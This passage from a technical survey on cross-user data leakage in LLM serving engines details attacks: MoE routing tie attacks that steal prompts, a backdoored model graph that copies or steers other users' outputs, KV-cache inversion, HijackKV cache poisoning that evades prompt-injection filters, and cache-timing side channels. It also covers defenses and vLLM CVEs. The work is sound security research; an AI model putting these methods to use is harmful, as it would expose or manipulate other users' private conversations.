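The answer was already easy to change because the model gave "2" a probability of only 25.9 percent and "1" about 20 percent. The attack worked when each expert's buffer had room for 20 or 40 percent of the batch's tokens and failed at 50 percent and above. When Hayes and colleagues put the same seven requests next to two other sums, one of the two answers changed.

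The router can also reveal the text of another user's prompt. In expert-choice routing, each expert takes the K tokens in the batch that score highest for it. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) exploited ties between two tokens for an expert's last place. Suppose the attacker already knows the start of Ana's prompt and guesses the next token. If the guess is right, the attacker's copy and Ana's original have the same internal vector and therefore the same score, so their order in the batch determines which one the expert drops. The attacker submits the batch in both orders and checks whether the output for their own copy changes as a tie would cause it to. If the guess is wrong, the scores differ and the order makes no difference. The attacker tries tokens until one matches, then moves on to the next position.

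The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, each a common English word, using about 100 queries per letter. The conditions favored the attacker, who had a copy of the model, decided where everyone's input went in the batch, and could have Ana's prompt processed repeatedly next to their own. Yona and colleagues also used only the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced its router, rounded the router's weights so that ties would occur, and limited guesses to 27 characters.

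The attack also scales badly. The attacker has to work out which experts a token passed through, and the number of possible paths is 2 to the power of the number of layers times the number of experts per layer. Two layers of 8 experts give 2¹⁶, or 65,536 paths. All 32 layers of Mixtral would give 2²⁵⁶, so an attack on a full model would need a way to avoid searching every path.

| Routing rule | What another user's text can change | Evidence |
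|---|---|---|
| Each token picks its experts, with no limit per expert | Nothing | The attack by Hayes and colleagues failed on Mixtral's standard implementation |
| Each token picks its experts, with a limited buffer | Whether a token reaches the experts it scored highest | One changed answer with an added limit, and one more on a similar prompt |
| Each expert picks its tokens from the whole batch | Which tokens an expert processes; ties can reveal text | 996 of 1,000 words recovered by Yona and colleagues from a two-layer model |

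Whether a current mixture-of-experts model is exposed therefore depends on whether its serving engine lets any expert reject a token because of other tokens in the batch. Operators can check this in the code if the model is open. Customers of a closed service usually can't check it, because the provider would have to disclose how it routes tokens when the model is in use, which may differ from how it routed them in training.

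If each expert must have a token limit, Hayes and colleagues recommend shuffling the order of requests and setting the limit high. Their attack failed against either measure, but they do not claim that either guarantees protection. Shuffling only randomizes whose tokens an expert drops. Removing the limit, or setting it to the number of tokens in the batch, removes the dependency between requests but wastes memory and computation.

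### A model altered to copy between users

Shared scales and full buffers mix users' data by accident and only slightly. Küchler and colleagues asked what an attacker could do by building the mixing into the model on purpose. Their attacker changes the model's architecture, the graph of operations, before a service starts to use it. The attacker could be an employee, or someone who converts a popular model to another format and uploads the result. The attacker then uses the service as an ordinary user, starting the prompt with a secret phrase.

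The added operations have two parts. One adds up a few of the numbers that the first layer stores in the KV cache for the start of the prompt and compares the sum with a constant. If they match, the other part redirects data between rows of the batch. The paper describes three attacks:

- Get copies the victim's output to the attacker. The victim still receives the normal answer and has no reason to suspect anything.
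- Set replaces the victim's output with the attacker's, so the victim receives an answer to a question that the attacker chose.
- Steer changes the victim's internal vectors in a direction that the attacker prepared in advance, which pushes the answer toward a certain kind of response.

Get and set work every time the secret phrase appears, because they copy memory. Neither reveals the victim's prompt, because the model has already processed it by the time the copying starts. Steering can reveal the prompt by making the model repeat it in its answer.

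Küchler and colleagues measured how often steering worked on three small models. To find the direction, they fine-tuned one or two layers on 100 texts paired with the response they wanted, then stored the change in the weights. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates over seven choices of layers, with the unaltered model's rate in parentheses.

| Intended effect on the answer | Gemma-2B | Qwen2-VL-2B | Apertus-8B |
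|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the user's prompt | 7–88% (8%) | 83–100% (6%) | 86–99% (5%) |
| Refuses the request | 9–100% (0%) | 40–100% (29%) | 25–100% (11%) |
| Threatens to report the user | 3–99% (2%) | 85–100% (0%) | 34–100% (0%) |

The low figures offer little comfort, because an attacker can test all the layers beforehand and use the best one.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a change. Get and set together add 19 operations to a model with more than 4,000, and 8 KB to a 5.7 GB file. The model behaves normally without the secret phrase. Targeting Ana would be difficult because the attacker does not control who shares the batch, but stealing from whoever happens to be there is easier.

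How much this matters to a service depends on where it gets the model's architecture. If its engine builds the model from the engine's own code and loads only the weights from a downloaded file, that file can't add operations to the model. A service that loads a complete graph, or runs code supplied with the model, has to trust whoever made that graph or code.

### Proving that a graph keeps users apart

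The attack has to move data from one user's row to another's, so software can find the connection between rows without knowing the secret phrase. Küchler and colleagues' Batch Isolation Checker goes through the model's graph before deployment and tracks which users could have influenced each number.

It gives every user in the batch a label, say 1 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 3 for a third user. Recording a full set of labels for every number in a large model would take a lot of memory, so the checker keeps only the smallest and the largest. A number that depends on Ana alone has the pair (1, 1). When an operation combines two numbers with the pairs (a, b) and (c, d), the result gets

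(min(a, c), max(b, d)).

Combining Ana's number with one from the third user gives (1, 3). We can't tell from the pair whether Ben contributed too, but two different labels are enough to prove a leak. Later operations can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum, so the two labels stay different all the way to the output. Weights belong to no user, so they get the pair (+∞, −∞), which leaves any pair it is combined with unchanged.

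Each type of operation has its own rule for passing on pairs. An activation function leaves a number's pair unchanged. In a matrix multiplication, each output number gets the combined pair of all the numbers used in its sum. DynamicQuantizeLinear takes a minimum and a maximum over the whole table, so both carry the pair (1, 3), which then spreads to every row. Finally, the checker compares each output's pair with the owner's label. If they all match, no user's data can reach another user's output through the graph, whatever inputs users send.

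Of the 1,680 files, the checker proved 361 free of leaks, found leaks in 269, and gave no conclusive result for the other 1,050. It could give one only if the file contained a valid graph with a recognizable batch dimension and tensor sizes that the software could fix in advance, and if the checker had a rule for every operation in the file. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a server with 32 virtual processors, which is a short time for a check that an operator runs once per model.

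A proof covers only the input sizes the checker ran with. A backdoor could be dormant at those sizes and active at others, so Küchler and colleagues advise operators to check every variant they deploy. The checker also can't yet handle models whose graph is determined only at runtime.

The ONNX models keep users in separate positions along a batch dimension, so the boundaries between users are part of the graph. An engine like vLLM instead joins users' tokens into one sequence and records the boundaries only in position indices, masks and block tables, which change at every step. A proof about a fixed graph would not establish that these values are correct.

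### A correct model with a wrong address

Küchler and colleagues also assume that the server handles batches correctly and that the compiled program does what the graph describes. CVE-2026-73558, the address error in a vLLM kernel that could give one user another's result, violates those assumptions.

The kernel belongs to the part of each layer that processes tokens one by one. NVIDIA's *Moe Activation Kernels* describes a similar operation. Each token's input row holds d "gate" values followed by d "up" values. The kernel applies a smooth function to each gate value, multiplies the result by the corresponding up value and writes the d products as output.

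The rows lie one after another in memory. vLLM's kernel calculated the start of a token's row as blockIdx.x × 2 × d. Here blockIdx.x is the number of the thread group, which is also the row number because each token has one group. According to NVD, this product could overflow, meaning it could become too large for its integer type. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, defines blockIdx.x as an unsigned 32-bit integer. If d is an ordinary 32-bit integer, the product starts again from zero when it reaches 2³² = 4,294,967,296.

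In Llama-3.3-70B, the 80-layer model from the earlier examples, d is 28,672, so each row has 57,344 numbers. Counting from zero, row 74,898 starts at position 4,294,950,912, just below the limit. The next row should start at

74,899 × 57,344 = 4,295,008,256,

which is 40,960 too large for the integer. The kernel therefore starts reading at position 40,960, in the middle of row 0. If row 0 belongs to Ana and row 74,899 to Ben, Ben's token continues through the model with numbers computed from Ana's. As with an altered block table, the address is valid and the kernel reports no error.

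In this example, the kernel would read Ana's last 16,384 up values as gate values and then continue into row 1, so Ben would get a jumbled result. If d is a power of two, the rows line up. With d = 16,384, for instance, row 131,072 starts where row 0 does, and Ben's token would receive Ana's entire activation. This fits NVD's description of a "partial or complete copy" of another user's result, though the entry does not give the integer type or the batch size needed.

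On these assumptions, vLLM's default settings would not trigger the flaw in the 80-layer model, because the default token budget is at most 16,384, far below 74,899. Operators can raise the budget. One user's configuration, posted on vLLM's forum in *Triton Error*, sets it to 65,536, which is still too low to trigger the flaw in this model. Splitting the layer across eight chips makes an overflow less likely, because each chip then handles an eighth of d and the first affected row is number 599,187. Wider layers and larger budgets make an overflow more likely.

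OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 5.3 out of 10. The score is based on an attack that is hard to carry out, needs no special privileges and depends on another user's action. The entry rates the effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as none. The integrity rating is hard to accept for a service that answers questions, because if Ben receives a result computed from Ana's text, he also gets a wrong answer to his own question.

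Version 0.27.0 fixes the error. OSV has no record of when the error entered the code and lists all earlier versions as affected. vLLM's release notes mention the fix only by number, in a list of first-time contributors, so operators who use the notes to decide whether to upgrade could easily miss it.

Other sizes in an engine can also overflow. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* describes a flaw in how vLLM loaded models in GGUF, a file format for quantized models. If a weight matrix had more elements than a signed 32-bit integer can count, the software filled only part of the memory set aside for it. The rest still held earlier data, possibly another user's, which the model used as weights. An attacker could cause this by publishing a model file with a large enough matrix, but only if someone loaded the file.

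Checking the model's graph would not catch either error. Shi and colleagues propose tracking an owner for each piece of GPU memory, which is closer to the level where these errors occur.

### Rounding that changes with the batch

Even with a clean graph and correct addresses, Ana's answer can depend on how busy the service is. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 both times. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

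A kernel that adds up thousands of numbers divides them among many threads and then combines the partial sums. The fastest way to divide them depends on the number of rows. For example, RMSNorm, a normalization step, adds up the squares of all the numbers in a row. Suppose each row has 8,192 numbers. If the kernel uses 1,024 threads per row for small batches, each thread adds 8 squares. If it uses 256 threads per row for large batches, each adds 32. Ana's row contains the same numbers in both cases, but the totals may differ in the last digit.

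Such a difference usually has no visible effect. But when two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, it can change which one is picked, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. Ana may therefore get two different answers to the same question even if the service always picks the most likely token.

Strictly speaking, this violates batch isolation, since adding Ben's request can change Ana's output. The change mostly carries information about the number of tokens in the batch. Sun and Xiao's definition of leakage compares secret texts of equal length, so it would ignore most of this information. Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception, because other users' text determines how many rows each expert receives, and a kernel might choose its order of additions based on that number.

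Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect by adding up each row in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Version 0.27.0 of vLLM includes a batch-invariant RMSNorm that fixes the block size, the number of threads that work on a row together. Matrix multiplication and attention also add up long lists of numbers, so their kernels must be batch-invariant too. A single kernel that changes its order with the batch would make the results depend on the batch again.

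A batch-invariant kernel is slower because it can't choose the best division of work for each batch. Suppose four users with long conversations are in decode, on a model with 8 key-value heads. Attention then consists of 4 × 8 = 32 independent pieces of work, while an NVIDIA H100 has 132 processing units. An ordinary kernel splits each conversation into enough stretches to use the spare units. A batch-invariant kernel can also split conversations, but only by a rule that ignores the other requests, such as starting a new stretch every 4,096 tokens. This can leave units idle when there are few requests, and when there are many it creates partial results that the kernel has to combine for no benefit. How much speed is lost depends on the model, the chip and the traffic.

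Operators can test batch isolation on real requests. Hayes and colleagues suggest running sensitive requests twice, in different batch orders, and investigating if the outputs differ significantly. With ordinary kernels, operators must judge which differences are significant, since rounding alone can change an answer. If every kernel is batch-invariant and the random choices in sampling are fixed, Ana's request should produce exactly the same numbers whether it runs alone or with other requests. Any difference then points to a fault, such as a full expert, a shared scale or a row read from the wrong address. The test doubles the computation for each request it covers, and it catches only faults that occur in the batch being tested. Testing Ana's request would miss a get attack, because the attack doesn't change her output.

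## Cached model state that reaches the wrong user

When a kernel reads a row from the wrong address, the error affects one pass through the model. An error in the KV cache lasts longer because every later step of the request reads the cache again. If the affected blocks stay in the prefix cache, other users' requests may read them hours after the original request ended.

After prefill, the model has Ana's letter only as keys and values. Someone who obtains these vectors can work out the text, because they are computed from the tokens by fixed arithmetic. Replacing them changes the model's answer but not the letter in the logs, so if the replacements come from a different letter, the model answers about that one.

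### Recovering a prompt from its keys and values

An engine may move blocks of the cache off the accelerator into CPU memory, send them from a machine that does prefill to one that does decode, or keep them in a storage pool. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadow in the Cache* that the cache is almost always sent and stored unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes would slow the service down. They argue that even services built on confidential computing move the cache out of protected memory for speed, which exposes it to the cloud company.

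The attack assumes an attacker who has the cache and the model's weights but can't see the computation. A provider that runs its own model has both the cache and the weights. If the service uses an open model, anyone who obtains the cache can download the weights.

The simplest attack recovers a token by reversing the calculation that produced its cached vectors. In the first layer, a token's value vector is v = xW, where x comes directly from the token's embedding and W is a fixed weight matrix. If W has an inverse, the attacker can compute x = vW⁻¹ and look up the token with that embedding. The same method works on keys once the attacker has undone the rotation that encodes each token's position.

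In deeper layers, x contains information from the preceding text and no longer matches any single token. Most current models also lack a suitable W. The 80-layer model from the earlier examples turns an x of 8,192 numbers into a v of 1,024, so many different x give the same v. The attack reproduced prompts perfectly on LLaMA-7B, an older model with a square W, and failed on most newer ones. It did work on LLaMA-3.2-1B, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the high rank of W relative to the size of x. But by the published configurations, that rank can be at most a quarter of the size of x, and the same limit applies to LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the attack failed, so the exception remains unexplained.

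A matrix without an inverse offers little protection, because the attacker only has to consider the values of x produced by the vocabulary's roughly 100,000 tokens. In the collision attack, the attacker appends a candidate token to the text recovered so far, runs the model on their own machine and measures how far the resulting vectors are from the stolen ones, which can come from any single layer's cache. The distances for wrong tokens follow a bell curve, and the distance for the right token is far smaller. The attacker's program tests candidates in groups of 256, starting with the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability. It accepts a token whose distance is more than three standard deviations below the group's mean, then moves on to the next position.

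This crude threshold also accepts about 0.13 percent of wrong tokens, so if the right token is the 64th candidate tested, the chance of reaching it without a false match is 91.8 percent. A false match also spoils the rest of the recovered text, because the program computes all later candidates from it. An attacker who can send known prompts to the service and inspect the resulting cache can measure how close a true match comes and adjust the threshold. With this profiling, the recovered prompts were almost identical to the originals on all five models whose exact weights the attacker had.

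In the injection attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into a copy of the model, adds an instruction to repeat the preceding text, and generates a response. This takes a single run and no search, but it requires the cache of every layer. The recovered text often preserves the meaning of the original better than its wording.

Luo and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 samples from real chatbot conversations. The table gives BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and scores below 0.1 are no better than chance. Ranges cover the first, middle and last layers.

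| Model attacked | Attacker's weights | Inversion, first layer | Collision | Collision with profiling | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Same | 1.00 | 0.45–0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Same | 1.00 | 0.79–0.89 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Same | 0.07 | 0.65–0.87 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Same | 0.23 | 0.55–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA-3.1-8B before fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.49–0.64 | 0.26–0.89 | 0.61 |
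| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 0.07 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.09 |

Fine-tuning a public model doesn't hide its users' prompts from someone who has the original model. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B have nearly the same design, but Meta trained them separately, and every attempt to use one model's weights to recover prompts from the other's cache failed. Keeping the weights secret protects the cache from outsiders, but not from the provider.

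As a defense, Luo and colleagues propose KV-Cloak, which scrambles each block before it leaves protected memory. If K is the matrix of a block's keys for one attention head, with b tokens and d numbers per token, KV-Cloak stores

K′ = S P (K + A) M.

S and M are secret matrices that the engine can invert. P shuffles the tokens in each block into a different random order. The shuffling doesn't affect attention, because each key already encodes its position. A adds large secret numbers that mark each token's place in the block. After undoing S and M, the engine reads the shuffled order from these marks, so it can subtract A without having stored P. Without the shuffling, an attacker could find S and M by sending chosen prompts and comparing the scrambled results.

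KV-Cloak reduced all three attacks to chance level and left benchmark scores almost unchanged. It took 15 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, compared with 3,021 for AES, a standard cipher. The comparison overstates KV-Cloak's speed advantage, because processors with built-in AES instructions can encrypt several gigabytes per second.

The security argument is also weaker for small blocks. Luo and colleagues estimate that finding the secret matrices takes (b²d + bd²) · b! steps. With vLLM's default of b = 16 tokens per block and d = 128, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ steps, which is within reach of a large computing cluster. By comparison, finding a 128-bit AES key takes up to 3 × 10³⁸ guesses. Blocks of 32 tokens would raise the estimate for KV-Cloak to about 10⁴¹ steps, provided nobody finds a shortcut.

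KV-Cloak doesn't separate users either. Judging by the key sizes in the paper, the whole service shares one set of matrices for each layer and head. If a wrong entry in Ben's row pointed to Ana's block, the engine would unscramble the block like any other.

### Changing cached values directly

An attacker who can write to the memory that holds the cache can also alter the cache. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three such attacks from earlier research. Malicious token injection adds noise to stored keys, sets them to zero or rotates them. HistorySwap overwrites part of a live conversation's cache with blocks computed in advance from a conversation on another topic. CacheTrap flips bits in stored values to make the model give a chosen wrong classification.

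Someone with this much access could often read the prompts or alter the model anyway. By tampering with the cache, they could also change a single conversation without leaving traces in the user's text, the logs or the model's weights. The evidence disappears when another request overwrites the altered cache blocks.

HistorySwap resembles a wrong entry in the block table, but the table is correct, so checking the table wouldn't reveal it. To detect it, the engine would need to store a checksum made with a secret key for each block and verify it before every read. This would add a lot of work to decode, which normally reads a request's whole cache for every new token.

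### A block table that points to someone else's blocks

An attacker who controls the engine can expose one user's cached state to another without changing the cached values. Shi and colleagues took over vLLM through CVE-2025-24357 and replaced a single function, get_block_table, so that Bob's row in the block table listed Alice's blocks. Alice and Bob sent greetings that differed only in the name. Attention for Bob's request used Alice's keys and values, and the model greeted both users as Alice.

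The kernels were unmodified and correctly processed the block numbers they received. Shi and colleagues compare this to a confused deputy, a trusted program that misuses its access because an attacker chooses its inputs. The leak happened entirely on the GPU, where they argue traditional security mechanisms wouldn't detect it.

Two short greetings are an easy case, and Shi and colleagues report no success rate for longer or less similar prompts. But their result agrees with that of Wang and colleagues, who altered one table entry and got a reply about another patient's lung cancer. In both tests, the model used the foreign blocks as ordinary context.

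An ownership check can stop this failure. The engine would record an owner for each block when assigning it. Before each step, it would compare the owner of every block in a request's row with the owner of the request. Blocks that hold the company's common instructions would need a separate label, because any user's row may contain them.

The engine can run this check itself if the cause is an ordinary bug, but if an attacker controls the engine, the check has to run elsewhere, because anyone who can replace get_block_table can also replace the check. Shi and colleagues therefore put theirs in a separate monitor program. Even then, checking the table before a step would miss a bit that Rowhammer flips after the check but before the kernel reads the table.

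### Blocks reused without clearing

Even when the table is correct, a block can contain someone else's data, because vLLM doesn't erase a block when a request ends. Zyz3366 (2026) reported this as a flaw to the vulnerability database VulDB in *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*. The reporter claims that a later request can decode from the old data, so one user's conversation can influence another user's response or "appear verbatim" in it. As evidence, the reporter describes concurrent requests that produced completely different outputs from run to run, even though the model always picked the most likely token. The reporter reproduced this in ten out of ten runs with no special server settings. VulDB accepted the report, and the flaw became CVE-2026-7141.

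The engine normally fills a slot with new data before attention uses it, except at the unused end of a request's last block. Ben's 540 tokens fill 33 blocks and 12 slots of another, so 4 slots keep their old contents, possibly from Ana's letter. A kernel may load the whole block and rely on a mask to give those 4 slots a weight of zero. Ana's data would then contribute nothing if it consists of ordinary numbers, because zero times an ordinary number is zero. But if a slot contains infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation), multiplying it by zero gives NaN, and any sum that includes NaN is also NaN.

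The proposed patch, reproduced in SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7141*, addresses only this narrower problem. vLLM already cleared reused blocks for models with Mamba layers, an alternative to attention, and the patch extends this to models with full attention. According to a comment in the patch, old slots at the end of a block can leak NaN or infinity into the masked calculation. Ben might then get garbled output, but he wouldn't get Ana's letter. SentinelOne's page, which carries a notice that its content is AI-generated, describes the flaw as remote code execution, but neither the report nor the patch supports this.

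Even the narrower problem may not explain what the reporter saw. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, lists the flaw as disputed in its August 25, 2026 version of the record and reports that the patch did not fix it. It also quotes a third party's harmless explanation that concurrent requests form batches of different shapes, which can lead to different kernels and different rounding.

The rounding explanation fits the reported evidence. The submission describes no case of a phrase from one user's request appearing in another user's answer, which would be much stronger evidence of a leak. Operators can test the rounding explanation by turning on vLLM's batch-invariant mode. If the outputs still vary, they need to look for another cause.

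The severity score is 6.3 out of 10 in GCVE and 2.9 in OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026). Both come from the same assessment, but the lower score reflects that the known exploit is only a proof of concept.

Zeroing each block before its next owner receives it would rule out a leak of old data. For Ana's 1,000 tokens, the engine would write 315 MiB of zeros, which takes about a tenth of a millisecond at the memory speed of an NVIDIA H100. This is worthwhile even if the disputed flaw doesn't exist, because a collision attack can't recover anything from a cleared block. But if the engine waits to clear a block until another request needs it, someone who copies the memory before then can still read Ana's letter.

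### A cache key that matches different text

The prefix cache has to keep old blocks intact, so its safety depends on giving them only to requests with the same text. vLLM calculates the key of the i-th full block as

keyᵢ = H(keyᵢ₋₁, tokens of block i, extra values),

where H is the hash function. Because each key includes the one before it, the keys form a chain.

The extra values cover differences that the tokens don't show. vLLM's documentation lists cache salts, image hashes and the IDs of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that customize a model. An image appears in the token list only as a row of identical placeholders. Without the image hash, Ana's X-ray and Ben's holiday photo could have the same key.

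The chain is safe only if different inputs give different keys. vLLM's documentation describes an early design of the prefix cache in which all blocks with the same hash could share the same physical memory. The engine used Python's built-in hash() function, which is made for fast lookups, not for resisting attackers.

NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail* explains how someone could exploit this. The first block has no predecessor, which Python represents as None. Since Python 3.12, the hash of None has been a predictable constant, so an attacker can calculate the keys in advance. An attacker who knows a prompt the service uses can look for a different text with the same key and send it first. The engine would then reuse the attacker's blocks for the real prompt.

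Because the keys are chained, a single collision can also affect later blocks. Suppose Ben finds 16 tokens with the same key as the first block of the company's instructions. After a restart, before anyone else has filled the cache, he sends these tokens followed by the rest of the instructions. The second key depends only on the first key and the tokens in the second block, so it and all later keys match too. The model would then work with Ben's 16 tokens in place of the company's first 16 for everyone who uses the assistant.

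Red Hat's *CVE-2025-25183* gives the flaw a low severity score of 2.6, on the basis that the attack is complex, requires an account and depends on another user's action. The score includes a low impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a post on vLLM's forum, puts more emphasis on leaks, and a collision could make Ben's request read Ana's blocks. However, Ben would need to know Ana's text, or at least its key, to cause a collision deliberately, and accidental collisions are very unlikely. If 64-bit keys behaved like random numbers, the chance of any collision among a million blocks would be about 1 in 37 million. The confidentiality rating therefore seems reasonable, but the integrity rating is too low for an attack that could replace part of a service's instructions.

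Strong hashing stops this failure. NVD lists version 0.7.2 as the fix, but vLLM's documentation says that keys were not guaranteed to be collision-free until version 0.11, which made SHA-256 the default. Nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. In the forum post's test on an Apple M2 chip, hashing 50,000 tokens took 3.64 milliseconds with SHA-256 and 0.83 milliseconds with hash(). Operators can still select the algorithm, so they should check that their configuration uses a strong one.

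### Blocks reused after different text

Even a perfect hash function doesn't help if the cache key leaves out the text before the block. Some newer systems omit that text on purpose. When an assistant adds several documents to each request, the same leaflet may come second in Ana's request and fourth in Ben's, so an exact prefix cache rarely finds a match. Position-independent caching reuses the cached state for a chunk of text wherever the chunk appears. Zhang and colleagues name LMCache as a commercial platform that does this.

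With an exact prefix cache, the stored keys and values match what the engine would compute for the new request, apart from rounding. An attacker who can only send requests can't influence them. With position-independent caching, a chunk's stored keys and values also depend on the text that preceded the chunk when someone first sent it. Zhang and colleagues found that different preceding text changed a chunk's keys by about 50 percent and its values by about 25 percent. In a separate test, 20 percent noise was enough to change a model's output.

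HijackKV exploits this dependence. Suppose a clinic's assistant adds the same leaflet to many requests. Ben sends 32 tokens of his own, followed by the leaflet. The engine caches the leaflet's keys and values, which Ben's tokens have influenced. When Ana asks about her medicine, the engine recognizes the leaflet's text in her request and reuses the cached keys and values. A filter that scans Ana's request for prompt injection can't detect Ben's tokens because they aren't in it.

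Ben needs only an ordinary account and the knowledge that the service shares chunks between users. He searches for his 32 tokens on his own computer with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which also defeated StruQ. In each round, his program computes the leaflet's cache with a candidate prefix placed before the leaflet, uses that cache to simulate Ana's question, and keeps the changes that make the wrong answer more likely.

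Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with 200 questions from each of four question-answering benchmarks, two of them medical, on three models with 8 billion parameters. The hijacked cache covered 30 percent of the victim's context. They report a headline success rate of 94 percent, which matches the average share of answers that changed in any way. The attacker's chosen wrong answer appeared 90 percent of the time on average across all models, benchmarks and reuse methods. Rephrasing the victim's question made little difference.

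These figures assume that the attacker has an exact copy of the model. Tokens optimized on Llama-3.1-8B produced the chosen answer in 35 to 38 percent of cases on Llama-3.3-70B and in 9 to 14 percent on Qwen3-4B. The attack sometimes works without optimization. In a test where optimized tokens always succeeded, a plain false statement placed before the chunk succeeded in 23.5 percent of cases.

The attack also depends on Ben's version of the leaflet being cached first, because the engine does not need to store it if a harmless copy is already there. Popular texts are usually cached already, and rare ones seldom appear in a victim's request, so Zhang and colleagues consider moderately shared documents the most practical targets. Ben may be able to measure response times to find out whether a text is already cached, but his test requests can themselves put harmless copies in the cache.

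Systems with position-independent caching already recompute some of the reused tokens in their new context, because reuse makes answers less accurate. On one benchmark, reuse without recomputation lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 73 to 58 percent. The research systems CacheBlend and EPIC choose which tokens to recompute differently. The table shows how often the attacker's chosen answer still appeared on that benchmark with each method and with random selection.

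| Share of reused tokens recomputed | Random selection | EPIC | CacheBlend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 85% | 89% |
| 20% | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| 30% | 65% | 71% | 73% |
| 40% | 43% | 63% | 55% |
| 50% | 31% | 49% | 38% |

When at least 20 percent of the reused tokens were recomputed, selecting them at random resisted the attack better than either system's rules, so the tokens that matter most for accuracy apparently differ from those that matter most for security. Combining the two systems' rules and recomputing 80 percent of the reused tokens lowered the attack's success rate to 11.5 percent, with 3.5 times the overhead of recomputing 20 percent. An attacker can also make the attack more robust to recomputation by including it in the search for the prefix. Recomputing every token would stop the attack, but the cache would then save no computation.

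Two other defenses, which remove suspicious entries from the cache, did worse and still let the attack succeed in 79 percent of cases after discarding half of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues also suggest refusing to reuse a chunk if its recomputed keys and values differ too much from the stored ones. They don't test this idea, and a suitable threshold may be hard to find, because harmless reuse also causes large differences.

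Keeping the attacker's text out of the shared chunk is safer. The engine can compute the leaflet's keys and values without any user's text before it, and Zhang and colleagues note that the attack applies less to services that encode documents independently this way. Alternatively, the service can share chunks only within a trust domain. Ana's request would then never use a copy of the leaflet that Ben had sent, but the engine would have to process the leaflet once for each domain.

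## What response times reveal about a shared prompt cache

Ben can learn something about Ana even from a prefix cache that never returns a wrong block, because a cache hit skips part of prefill and the first token arrives sooner. He submits a text that he thinks Ana may have sent and times the reply.

The more work the engine skips, the sooner the first token arrives. *Governing the KV Cache* reports tests of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an NVIDIA A100. With a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the prefix was new and 32.8 milliseconds when it was in the cache. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. These times come from the server's own counters, so they exclude the network delays that Ben would also measure. Caching the longer prefix saved about 0.055 milliseconds per token. At that rate, a match on a single 16-token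 block would save less than a millisecond, which ordinary variation in response times could easily hide.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) compared response times for cache hits and misses on models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The gap between them grew with prefix length and model size, and shrank on faster chips. The smallest model showed no visible gap. As more requests arrived per second, queueing delays hid the gap on every model. A busy server therefore looks safe, but only if Ben times only the request that contains his guess.

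Vulnerability databases list this channel in vLLM as CVE-2025-46570. The advisory reports its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cache hit looks faster than a randomly chosen miss. The AUC was 0.571 for a shared prefix of one token, little better than chance, and 0.99 for eight tokens. Both prefixes are too short to produce a hit with vLLM's default blocks of 16 tokens, so the test must have used smaller blocks.

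### Confirming a guess and reconstructing a prompt

Ben can test only text that he submits himself. The company's instructions end 4 slots into a block, and the first 12 tokens of Ana's question fill the rest. The service puts the same instructions before Ben's text, so he has to guess only those 12 tokens, but he must get them all right in the same request. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, trying every combination could take 10⁶² requests.

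Suppose, however, that a clinic's software writes the request from a form, and Ben knows everything in it except an eight-digit patient number. There are 100 million possible numbers, but he needs only one request to check whether the clinic has just asked about a particular patient. *Governing the KV Cache* distinguishes reconstructing an unknown text from confirming a known one. Larger blocks make reconstruction harder but do not prevent confirmation. By going through a list of patient numbers, Ben could find out whom the clinic dealt with recently without recovering anything that anyone wrote.

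A hit shows only that someone sent the text recently enough for the cache to still hold it. Ben's own request also puts the text into the cache, so a second try would be fast even if no one else had sent it.

Private details are often guessable. Pennas and colleagues ran a detection tool on three collections of real chats and found personal information in 19 to 27 percent of the prompts. BERT, a small, older language model, recovered between 23 and 53 percent of these details after the researchers hid them. An attacker could test such guesses against the cache to find the right one.

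Reconstructing a prompt works best when the cache can match single tokens, as SGLang's does, because the attacker can then extend a known beginning one token at a time. PromptPeek, an attack that Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, does this by observing the order of replies, so it doesn't need to measure milliseconds. It exploits a scheduling rule called longest prefix match, under which the engine first serves the waiting request with the most cached text. According to Sun and Xiao, the attacker sends candidate continuations between two batches of filler requests, each large enough to make the others wait. If a candidate matches the victim's prompt, the engine moves it forward and its reply arrives out of order. The attacker keeps that token and tries the next position.

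*Governing the KV Cache* instead describes PromptPeek as an attack in which the attacker times each prompt on a list of plausible ones and compares the pattern with one computed in advance. Sun and Xiao quote the PromptPeek paper as mentioning observing "the return order", which supports their version. In both accounts, the attacker needs prior knowledge, either a good supply of likely next tokens or a list that already contains the prompt.

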